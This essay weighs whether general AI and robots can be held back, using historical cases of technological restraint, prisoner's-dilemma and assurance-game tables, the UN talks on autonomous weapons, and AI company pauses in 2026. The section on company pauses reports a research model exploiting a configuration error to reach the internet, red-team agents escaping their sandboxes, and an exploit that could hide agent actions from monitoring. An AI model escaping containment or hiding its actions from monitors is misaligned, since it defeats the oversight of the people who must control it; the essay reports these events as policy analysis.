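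A disconnected robot could also carry a general AI on board, and people could still update its software. The ban would work much better with RAND's proposed limits on a robot's computing power and its rule that people must authorise new controllers. But inspectors would have to examine software as well as hardware, so the ban would lose some of its cost advantage.

Governments could adopt the bar on network control first. They would be least likely to regret it, because it protects against ordinary criminals as well as advanced AI. But it would not keep AI dependent on people for long if robots with their own general AI became common. A cap would do that better, but governments have limited time to agree on one. If China's output of humanoids doubled every year from 100,000 in 2026, its factories alone would have made more than a million by the end of 2029.

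## What abandoned and delayed technologies show

Halting general AI or withholding robots would mean giving up something valuable before having it. Both sides look to history to see whether people ever do that. Barnett and colleagues cite nuclear weapons and encryption, while Heninger cites American nuclear power. Anyone can find examples to suit a conclusion, so it matters how researchers collected theirs.

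### Two collections of cases

Matthijs Maas, who studied AI governance at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compiled the larger collection. In online comments, he said it had about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, held back from or abandoned a technology. He called the list preliminary and said many of the cases needed much more analysis. He also rated how strong the restraint was and how well each case applies to general AI, but called these ratings subjective.

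*Paths Untaken*, a 2022 Verfassungsblog essay, includes several cases of abandoned technology. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton nuclear weapon, as powerful as about 670,000 Hiroshima bombs, but it never got past the design stage. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", a radiological weapon. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year AI programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing, such as simulating nuclear explosions.

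Other cases on the list involve no decision to hold back. The flying shuttle arrived only in 1733, after five thousand years of weaving, apparently because nobody had thought of it sooner. Investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. These cases show that a useful technology can arrive very late, but not that people can agree to do without one.

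AI Impacts has a smaller collection with a stricter definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but didn't pursue it, because of concerns about harm that wouldn't directly affect them. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then choose a promising one and answer a standard set of questions about it. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases they have investigated (geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers) and another eleven that they consider plausible but haven't studied, including airships, fracking and dietary restrictions.

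This definition leaves out people who give up a technology for their own safety. That makes it stricter than the debate about AI requires, because a company that expects superintelligence to kill everyone has a selfish reason to stop.

### Cooling the planet

The most commonly discussed form of geoengineering would put reflective particles into the stratosphere to reduce the sunlight reaching the ground, as large volcanic eruptions sometimes do. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger estimates that this would directly cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring a worldwide benefit of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Side effects, such as weaker solar power and possibly poorer harvests, might cost up to about $100 billion a year more. Even with these included, the lowest estimate of the benefit is about nine times the highest estimate of the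 cost.

No government has tried geoengineering, and Heninger traces this to opposition at the research stage. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, and the reports they write for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change don't recommend experiments. Government funders seem to follow those reports, so they rarely pay for the research. When somebody proposes an outdoor experiment, environmental groups campaign against it. Researchers tried to arrange two such experiments between 2010 and March 2023, but neither took place. Large countries are unwilling to use a method that nobody has tested outdoors, and opponents object to the tests because nobody has shown the method to be safe.

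Geoengineering was less tempting than the trillions of dollars in potential gains suggest, because those gains would be spread across the whole world. Heninger estimates that a single large country would gain a net of around $10 billion a year. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for the same amount or less. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) likewise reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the climate.

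The benefit is also uncertain. Heninger considers the risks of geoengineering much smaller than those of unchecked warming. But Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, writes that after six decades of research nobody can say whether the world could ever use the method responsibly. If it turned out to do serious harm, governments would have given up much less than Heninger's figures suggest.

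### A taboo that ended quickly

For decades most scientists wouldn't publish on geoengineering. Gruener dates the first papers to the 1960s, but only one or two appeared each year before 2006. That year the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than fifty papers a year. The restraint had depended on the disapproval of a small profession, and it ended once one of that profession's most respected members changed his mind.

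The taboo on solar geoengineering experiments is weakening too. Hundreds of researchers had signed an agreement calling for an end to public funding of the field, but Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 people attended a three-day summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik in October 2026. According to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026), the start-up Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and hopes to sell its services to governments. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported in March that the company planned to start outdoor experiments in April. A United Nations convention discourages large-scale use but does not explicitly prohibit small commercial tests.

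Stardust is still a long way from cooling the planet. At Heninger's lowest cost estimate, $75 million would pay for about 27 days of cooling. But a company that sells cooling has a commercial reason to push for its use, which academic researchers lacked, and AI companies have had that kind of reason for years.

### What countries lost by refusing nuclear power

Refusing nuclear power has cost some countries a great deal. AI Impacts estimates the cost to the United States by supposing that a fifth of its electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, came from nuclear plants instead of coal. If regulation allowed nuclear electricity to cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal, the country would save

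800 million MWh × $20 = $16 billion a year.

Coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power kills about 0.03. The switch from coal to nuclear would therefore prevent roughly 20,000 early deaths a year. If the nuclear plants replaced natural gas instead, they would prevent only about 2,400 deaths and save little or no money.

Heninger's $20 saving is plausible, but only if American companies could build nuclear plants as cheaply as South Korea does. He starts from a price of $150 per megawatt-hour for new American nuclear power, of which construction accounts for about 80%, or $120. South Korea builds for about a quarter as much, which would cut the construction portion to $30 and the total to $60. He uses an estimate of $70 to $160 for coal.

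Different events led countries to turn away from nuclear power. In the United States, campaigners couldn't defeat it nationally even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. But as safety rules tightened, reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. In Italy, voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country shut all four of its plants by 1990. A later government wanted to build new ones, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan.

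Angela Merkel's government reversed Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power slowly, but after Fukushima it decided to close the plants after all. A study that Heninger cites found that closing half of them cost $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and another $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. The gain from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents was $0.2 billion.

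France generates 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, while Japan shut all its reactors after Fukushima and has since restarted some. Politics can determine whether a country uses a technology, even when refusing it leads to more deaths. But these refusals together would not have prevented the invention of nuclear power, because other countries kept building plants.

### How many countries gave up the bomb

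Maas writes that governments undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Many people around 1960 would have found that hard to believe. If the count includes all nine countries that have nuclear weapons today, then 22 to 29 programmes, or 71% to 76%, ended without a lasting arsenal.

Several governments have decided against having nuclear weapons. Their decisions are good evidence that a government can turn down a powerful weapon, but poor evidence that the world can prevent one from being developed, because the United States had built and used the bomb before most of them decided. A country could also give up its programme and still be protected by another country's nuclear weapons, as South Korea was after it ended its programme under American pressure.

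The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented in 1946, would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities and the raw materials for them. The plan failed, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that AI researchers mostly treat it as a warning. One lesson they draw is that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The lesson applies to any AI treaty that would freeze development while one country was ahead.

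### Gene-edited children

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created gene-edited babies, and he spent three years in prison for it. The babies can pass the changes to their descendants. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026) reports that American law forbids using edited embryos to create babies. Bibaleze.si's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian article, reports that Britain and many other countries also have bans. These bans and strong disapproval among scientists have kept the practice extremely rare, but they didn't stop He Jiankui from trying it.

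Companies are now working towards legal use. Truthdig's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three start-ups that want to edit embryos: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March after a dispute between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. When NPR visited its New York laboratory in September, Origin was taking stem cells from donated embryos and testing which gene editors might safely correct inherited diseases in them. The work is at a very early stage.

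Preventive has raised $30 million from investors including Sam Altman and, according to reports relayed by Bibaleze.si, has considered doing early research in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules are looser. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says the company has no current plans to implant edited embryos and will publish its results before considering clinical trials. The bans still constrain these companies, because none of them can sell an edited baby in the United States. But this restraint has only mattered in practice since the 2010s, when tools first became precise enough to edit embryos.

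### What could replace each technology

Barnett and colleagues claim that people give up a technology only if it has a close substitute. The four cases vary in how well they fit this substitute test.

| Technology | Nearest substitute | What the test predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Cutting emissions, at a much higher cost | Somebody will use it | No government has |
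| Nuclear power | Coal and gas, often at a similar or lower price | Some countries can give it up | Some did, but others built more |
| Nuclear weapons | Nothing as powerful, though some countries can rely on an ally's | Some countries will build them | Nine have them, and most others that considered them gave up |
| Gene-edited children | Embryo screening, for many couples | Most people can give them up | Many countries forbid them, but one scientist went ahead |

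Embryo screening is a close substitute because doctors can test a couple's embryos and implant one that hasn't inherited the disease. Screening doesn't help couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease, or anyone who wants to add a trait that neither parent has. By that test, we should expect more pressure on the bans if companies started to offer enhancements.

Geoengineering is the exception. It costs far less than cutting emissions, though it does not address the cause of warming, so on a simple reading of the test somebody would already be using it to cool the planet. Barnett and colleagues can reply that their full claim covers only technologies with large, quick advantages. Geoengineering would work within months or years, but warming is not yet doing very much damage, and a country that cooled the planet would cool it for its rivals too.

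This reply is reasonable, but it means the test must also require that whoever builds the technology can keep much of the benefit. Rick Korzekwa, who drew general lessons from the three cases investigated in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, considers developers' inability to do so the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. A company that builds a nuclear plant isn't paid for the deaths it prevents. He expects AI developers to keep more of the value they create, and notes that Microsoft had already invested $10 billion in OpenAI by early 2023.

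By the amended test, general AI is harder to give up than any of the four technologies except nuclear weapons. Capable robots are easier to give up for now, because a human worker can do the same job and usually costs less. They will become harder to give up if they get cheaper than human workers, and their makers could then keep much of the benefit.

### How AI and robots compare

Maas lists features that seem to have helped individual governments or companies hold back from a technology: it took a long time to develop and might not pay off, it offered nothing profitable along the way, one institution controlled the work, or the public disliked it. He thinks these features are absent or weaker in AI. Korzekwa adds that restraint was easier when limits on use also slowed development, and when regulators could recognise what somebody was building. General AI and robots differ on several of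 these points.

| Feature that favours restraint | Named by | General AI | Capable robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long development with an uncertain payoff | Maas | Weak, because developers keep releasing better models | Fairly strong, because good hands have eluded engineers for sixty years |
| Nothing profitable along the way | Maas | Absent, because companies sell each model | Mostly absent, because companies sell simpler robots |
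| One institution controls the work | Maas | Absent, though few companies make the chips | Absent, because many companies make robots and parts |
| Public dislike | Maas | Moderate, and often about data centres | Moderate, and strongest where jobs are at risk |
| Limits on use slow development | Korzekwa | Uncertain, because laboratories can improve models without selling them | Strong, because robots need practical experience and mass production |
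| Regulators can recognise it | Korzekwa | Weak, because training resembles other computing | Strong for the body, weak for the software |

By this comparison, robots are easier to hold back than general AI, mainly because of the last two features. Nuclear power shows how limits on use can slow development. At first, the cost of building nuclear capacity fell by a constant fraction each time the world's total capacity doubled. From about 1970, opposition and regulation led companies to build fewer plants and run fewer small design experiments, so they had less chance to learn how to build cheaply. If governments kept robots out of most workplaces, manufacturers would lose the data and sales they need to improve their robots. An AI company, by contrast, could keep using its best models for its own research even if it couldn't sell them.

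Carlsmith points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the narrow supply chain for chips gives governments some leverage, which partly makes up for general AI's weak scores. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is also more optimistic about restraint within a country than between countries. Nuclear power fits that pattern, since each government that refused it acted alone.

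These features can change. When DARPA ended its programme in the early 1990s, thinking machines were a distant prospect with few customers, and a single agency could withdraw most of the programme's money. Today's AI companies have many investors and paying customers. A government could have stopped AI much more easily then, although few people saw a reason to.

Restraint would also have to be more complete for general AI than for robots. Korzekwa notes that the dangers of most past technologies grew with the number built, so someone who worries about nuclear waste will think two plants are about twice as bad as one. The United States reduced its risk of nuclear accidents by building fewer plants, even though France built more. But a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, a policy that worked as well as American nuclear regulation would still fail. The danger from robots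 depends more on how many are built, so partial restraint would be more useful.

### Forgotten cases and false ones

Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens, because they forget technologies that nobody built. Failed arms control agreements are well known, but few people have heard of Teller's unbuilt ten-gigaton bomb. Governments may also have abandoned projects without leaving public records. When people do hear of an abandoned technology, they tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that its developers would have raced to build it if it could have.

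People often mistake a technology's failure to compete for a decision to resist it. *Paths Untaken* says that electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, then declined because petrol cars seemed more masculine and suited to touring. One reader of the essay found this deeply implausible, arguing that batteries couldn't compete with petrol until recently and that the energy they store for their weight rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. On this account, drivers chose petrol cars because they were better, so the case doesn't show people resisting a tempting technology.

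Another reader replied that performance and taste are hard to separate, since electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter journeys and didn't need a hand crank. More demand might also have brought more investment in batteries. The effect of lost sales on nuclear power suggests this could be true. But the first reader's explanation is simpler, and the case shouldn't count as restraint unless there is evidence that electric cars would have sold well without the prejudice.

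The same doubt affects other cases on both lists. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, and airships may have declined more because of their performance than because of moral objections. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* distinguishes pauses that occurred because a technology became harder to improve from pauses with an outside cause. Only the second kind is a useful guide to what a deliberate halt could do.

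### Why the lists can't give a percentage

Neither collection can show what share of tempting technologies people resist, because both projects searched for cases of delay or restraint and have no matching list of equally tempting technologies that people built anyway. The collections therefore can't provide a starting estimate of how likely people are to resist general AI.

Maas's 160 candidates don't show how often people resist tempting technologies, because nobody has counted how many comparable temptations there have been. If all 160 were genuine, people would have resisted half of the temptations if there had been 320 in all, but only 1% if there had been 16,000. It isn't clear how anyone could count them, because forgotten technologies would be missing from that count too. Closer study might also remove many of the 160.

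The result would also depend on what we count. If we count each country's programme separately, governments abandoned 71% to 76% of the nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. If we count technologies, nuclear weapons are a single case in which restraint failed. Counting technologies is closer to the question of whether general AI is inevitable, since one developer is enough to build it. The count by country is a better guide to how many countries might choose to do without it.

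A reader of AI Impacts' essay on muddling along objected that historical analogy can't account for unprecedented change. That objection is fair for general AI, which could do the work of its own inventors. But it applies equally to people who think general AI is inevitable, because they also rely on historical analogies, to aluminium, telephones and nuclear weapons.

The cases disprove the claim that people always adopt a technology once its benefits greatly outweigh its drawbacks. Germany accepted about a thousand extra deaths a year to give up half its nuclear plants, and scientists kept geoengineering out of their journals for decades. Korzekwa suggests that such refusals last partly because regulators take the blame when they approve something that goes wrong, but get little credit when it goes well and are rarely held responsible for what they fail to approve. Korzekwa also thinks that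 ethical concerns, enforced by review boards, have kept trials that deliberately infect volunteers rare. Researchers ran the first such trial of a COVID vaccine only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested by other methods, although an earlier trial might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month. A regulator with authority over AI might be just as cautious.

The four cases are less encouraging about preventing general AI everywhere. None of them involved every country giving up something that a single builder could have profited from quickly. Most of the countries that refused nuclear weapons or nuclear power did so only after seeing the technology in use, as at Hiroshima, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Geoengineering and gene-edited children are better precedents for stopping general AI in advance, because scientists opposed both before anyone had tried them. But He Jiankui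 created gene-edited babies anyway, and companies are now challenging both restraints. Waiting for an accident would be riskier with AI because, as *The Closing Window* points out, governments couldn't verify that every copy of a dangerous model had been deleted.

The delays in these cases also lasted decades more often than centuries. The longest deliberate delay in Maas's essay is a 250-year ban on firearms under Japan's Tokugawa shoguns. They had largely closed the country to foreigners and faced little threat of invasion for most of that time. No government deciding about AI today is as free of rivals as the shoguns were.

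## Whether rival states and companies hold back

The main argument that general AI is inevitable, made by Barnett and colleagues and by Dafoe, is that anyone who holds back will fall behind rivals who don't. Such a race can happen even if nobody wants general AI for its own sake, as long as each rival would hate to be the only one without it.

### A race with and without danger

Game theorists call this kind of race a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built. In Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, applies the term to military AI. Governments want to restrict it, but not in ways that a less careful enemy could exploit.

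Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to build general AI. The numbers below are invented. They show how much better or worse off each country would be than if neither built it, with the American result first.

| | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| The US holds back | 0, 0 | −4, 4 |
| The US builds | 4, −4 | −1, −1 |

A country that builds alone gains 4, and the other loses 4. If both build, neither gets ahead, and each loses 1 because racing is expensive. If China holds back, the US gets 4 by building and 0 by holding back. If China builds, the US loses 1 by building and 4 by holding back. Building is better for the US in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to China. So both build and each loses 1, although each would have had 0 if both had held back.

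This table leaves out any danger from the AI itself. People who want a halt fear that it would harm everyone, including the country that built it. Suppose both governments expect a harm of 5 to each country if one builds, and 6 if both do, because a race leaves less time for safety. Subtracting these amounts gives a different game:

| | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| The US holds back | 0, 0 | −9, −1 |
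| The US builds | −1, −9 | −7, −7 |

If China holds back, the US now prefers to hold back too, because it would lose 1 by building alone. If China builds, the US still prefers to build, because it would lose 7 by building and 9 by holding back. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each country would rather keep a joint halt than break it but doesn't want to drop out of a race alone, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

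### How much fear and how much trust

Fear of AI turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game when the expected harm from one builder exceeds the gain from building alone, which is 4 here. Expected harm is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do. If a disaster would do 100 units of harm to a country, its government would have to put the chance above 4% for the game to change. A government that put it at 1% would still want to build.

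Both countries will hold back only if both governments fear the harm. If only the US expects it, China's payoffs are the same as in the first table, so China builds regardless of what the US does. The US then gets −9 if it holds back and −7 if it builds, so it joins a race that it thinks is a terrible idea.

Even if two governments both fear AI, they need some trust in each other to hold back. Let p be the probability the US assigns to China holding back. Holding back is then worth −9(1 − p) to the US, and building is worth −p − 7(1 − p), so holding back is better only if p is more than two-thirds. A government that saw a 50% chance of its rival cheating would therefore build, however sincerely it feared AI. Inspections like those in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty could make each government confident enough that the other is holding back.

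Inspections can also help governments that aren't afraid. Suppose the two countries in the first table agree to hold back, and each will start building as soon as it catches the other cheating. If inspectors catch a fraction v of cheats, a cheat can expect

−1 × v + 4 × (1 − v) = 4 − 5v.

A government should expect to lose by cheating only if inspectors catch more than 80% of cheats. If both governments expected a harm of 2 if one of them built AI and 3 if both did, they would still be in a prisoner's dilemma. But cheating would then be worth 2 − 6v, where v is the share of cheats caught, so catching slightly more than a third would be enough to deter it. The more harm governments expect from AI, the less reliable inspections have to be.

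If the competing companies are all in one country, a court could also make holding back the best choice for each of them by imposing a fine of more than 4 on any company that built general AI. The companies would not have to fear AI or trust their competitors. No court can impose such a fine on the United States and China.

The tables show one choice, but real rivals make many. This makes restraint easier if each can see what the other is doing and respond, unless one could gain a lead so large that no response would help. Rivalry therefore makes general AI inevitable only if governments and companies hold particular beliefs about danger and about each other. Their behavior in 2026 is some evidence of those beliefs.

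### Autonomous weapons at the UN

Governments have been discussing a ban on autonomous weapons, one kind of autonomous robot, for more than a decade. Once a person activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets by itself. The person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A drone that somebody steers to its target is not an autonomous weapon.

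The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays a Guardian report, says the convention has produced no new weapons law in thirty years. Countries that wanted to ban cluster munitions negotiated outside the convention and agreed a treaty in 2008.

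In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons by 2026. According to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026), Guterres wanted countries to conclude a binding treaty before the end of 2026. In September 2026 an expert group agreed on parts of a possible text, but not on whether it would be binding. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for negotiations on new rules, with five against and nine abstaining. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) recorded 156 votes for a weaker resolution in the same committee a year earlier, with five against and eight abstentions.

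In the 2026 vote, 92% of participating countries wanted negotiations. But most of the leading military powers did not vote for them, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* and Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

| Country | Vote on 29 October 2026 | Position on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Proposed five years of work on a non-binding text |
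| Russia | Against | Objected to negotiations of any kind |
| Israel | Against | Opposed binding rules |
| China | Abstained | Favours binding rules "when conditions have matured" |

North Korea and Belarus also voted against. Antena 3 lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, but also reports that European states were open to a new protocol.

The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account of what followed, though Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty. A clear majority initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, its supporters gave up one phrase after another. At about two o'clock on Saturday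 morning, the draft still included a commitment to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, they had dropped both phrases. The countries agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and gave themselves two years to do it.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes her as saying that a binding treaty was still possible, since the experts can recommend one. She is right that it is possible, but Russia and the United States can each block one at any time. Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the convention, as states did for cluster munitions, but it would probably bind only countries already willing to do without the weapons.

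### What armies were using meanwhile

Russia has reportedly used fully autonomous drones to kill people in Ukraine, and Ukrainian companies are working on autonomous swarms. North Korea announced an AI torpedo system the week before the conference. But these weapons are not yet common. Even activists describe the use of drones that choose their own targets as limited to some instances, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

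Outsiders often can't tell how much a person had to do with a particular attack, so it is hard to be more exact. According to Antena 3, Israel and the United States used AI targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. These systems help pick targets, but if a person approves each strike, the weapon is not autonomous. The slow spread of autonomous drones also doesn't prove restraint, since armies may be waiting for them to work better.

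China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the countries that would not sign even a joint declaration on military AI in early 2026, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The article on Newswav argues that the American and Chinese refusals made other countries more hesitant, as we would expect in an assurance game. A country that might have held back with others has less reason to do so once the strongest military powers have refused.

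The failure in Geneva is strong evidence that armed autonomous robots are coming. It is weaker evidence that general AI is coming, because an autonomous weapon mostly endangers the people it attacks. A government can accept that such weapons are dangerous and still want them, as in the first table. People who want to halt general AI think it would endanger its builder. A government that came to agree would have a reason to hold back that armies don't have with drones.

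A ban on autonomous weapons is also unusually hard to verify. A drone that needs a person's approval to fire may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could quickly turn one into the other. Limits on training leading AI models would be easier to verify because the training takes a building full of chips.

### What the AI companies stopped

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for outside oversight and a slower pace of AI development. The four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development within nine hours that day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped some of their work.

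| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training and evaluating its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October 2026 | Training resumed after security repairs |
| Anthropic | Pre-training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller research projects |
| Anthropic | Using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones | 14 days after it finishes training each such model | Safety and security work |

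OpenAI paused frontier model training because one of its research models had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet by using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training.

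Outsiders can't be sure that the repairs worked. The AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found an exploit in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

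Anthropic's delay is more interesting because no incident forced it. In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei said the company had postponed pre-training, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from huge amounts of data. He said the delay was meant to improve the model's security and alignment, meaning how well it does what people intend. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, that more than 100 other employees were following, and that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

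These events disprove the claim that competition never lets anyone slow down. A company that believed the first table would keep building whatever its rivals did. But OpenAI stopped and said that this hurt it competitively, and Anthropic stopped before anything had gone wrong. Investors evidently weren't very worried by Anthropic's delay. The company had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market less than two weeks before the essay, and its shares rose 16% on the day the essay appeared, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, because a broker also recommended the shares that day and they joined an MSCI index.

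The pauses are much weaker evidence that a lasting halt is possible. Both companies stopped to continue more safely. An AI that escapes onto the internet can also hurt its developer more than rivals, so OpenAI had a reason to fix the leak even if it cared only about winning.

The pauses were short compared with the companies' leads. If the nearest Chinese company is still about six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, OpenAI's 11 days used up 6% of that lead and Anthropic's six weeks will use up about 23%. Anthropic took a bigger risk with OpenAI, which is much closer to it than any Chinese company is. But neither company has yet had to decide whether to stay paused after a rival overtook it.

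*AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), which reprints an Axios article, says that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. If companies depend on a small number of skilled people, as Borretti and Drago believe, these employees may have more influence than outside campaigners.

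### Asking for a law

Amodei doesn't expect voluntary pauses to be enough, and wants Congress to set binding rules for every developer of the most powerful models. He proposes that companies assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the model, and the regulator could block its release. Independent assessors would work inside each company, as supervisors do in banks. The law would also restrain the use of AI to improve its successors and the overall pace of frontier development. He would rather forbid companies to develop models beyond certain levels of ability without safeguards than limit their computing power.

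One part of the plan would stop companies from using a much more capable new model to develop the next one during the new model's first 60 to 90 days. If each generation of models now takes six months and depends entirely on the one before, the wait would stretch this to eight or nine months, and a general AI that was three years away would take four to four and a half. The real delay would be shorter unless the regulator extended the wait, because researchers could keep working with the older model. In Borretti's terms, such a law might make general AI 5-inevitable instead of 3-inevitable, but would not prevent it.

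OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal a few hours after Amodei's second essay. They want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and to let companies raise the limit step by step as they prove their safeguards. They wrote that they would rather give up superintelligence than create it at the expense of human control. This is the preference of a player in the assurance game, and OpenAI accordingly asked for common standards so that careful companies don't lose to careless ones.

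OpenAI's proposal shows how hard it would be for rivals to trust each other to hold back. The company suggests tracking a model's intelligence by how well it predicts the next piece of a text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate this in different ways, so the results are hard to compare. Without a common measure, a company can't tell whether its rivals are staying below a limit. OpenAI also didn't say what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

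David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large companies can easily pay for audits, but firms that make many small custom models can't. Amodei says the law should cover only developers at or near the frontier. But he would let regulators decide where that begins, so Sacks's concern is reasonable. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is capture, which he says usually happens slowly and out of public view.

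The companies may well have selfish motives for supporting a slowdown. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, points out that each new model costs far more than the last, so a slowdown would save them money. This makes a slowdown more likely, because companies would support it even if they weren't afraid of AI. Chip suppliers have the opposite interest, because fewer new models would mean fewer orders. Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia until November, disagreed with the call to slow down.

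Competition law also discourages rivals from pausing together. If they agreed to slow down, a court might treat them as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. So the companies have some reason to say they need a law, and their failure to arrange a joint pause doesn't prove that they didn't want one.

They didn't have that law by the end of November. On 29 September the main companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. It imposes no fine on a company that breaks that promise, so it does little to change the first table. According to Ya Libnan's article, there were no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay.

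### Washington and Beijing

An American law would not bind Chinese companies, so a worldwide slowdown also depends on the American and Chinese governments. They held their first dialogue on AI in September. Trump was publicly rejecting limits on AI at the time, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). That month, he and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

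Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not start major military actions without human involvement. The Chinese account is vaguer. Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

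Neither country gives up much by making such a promise. A general who wants to win would have good reason to decide personally whether to start a war anyway, and the promise leaves armies free to use autonomous drones in smaller actions. In Geneva that same week, American diplomats mentioned the two presidents' discussions of human control but hesitated to accept a binding treaty. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that his government had just tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, and that he thought American companies had to keep their lead.

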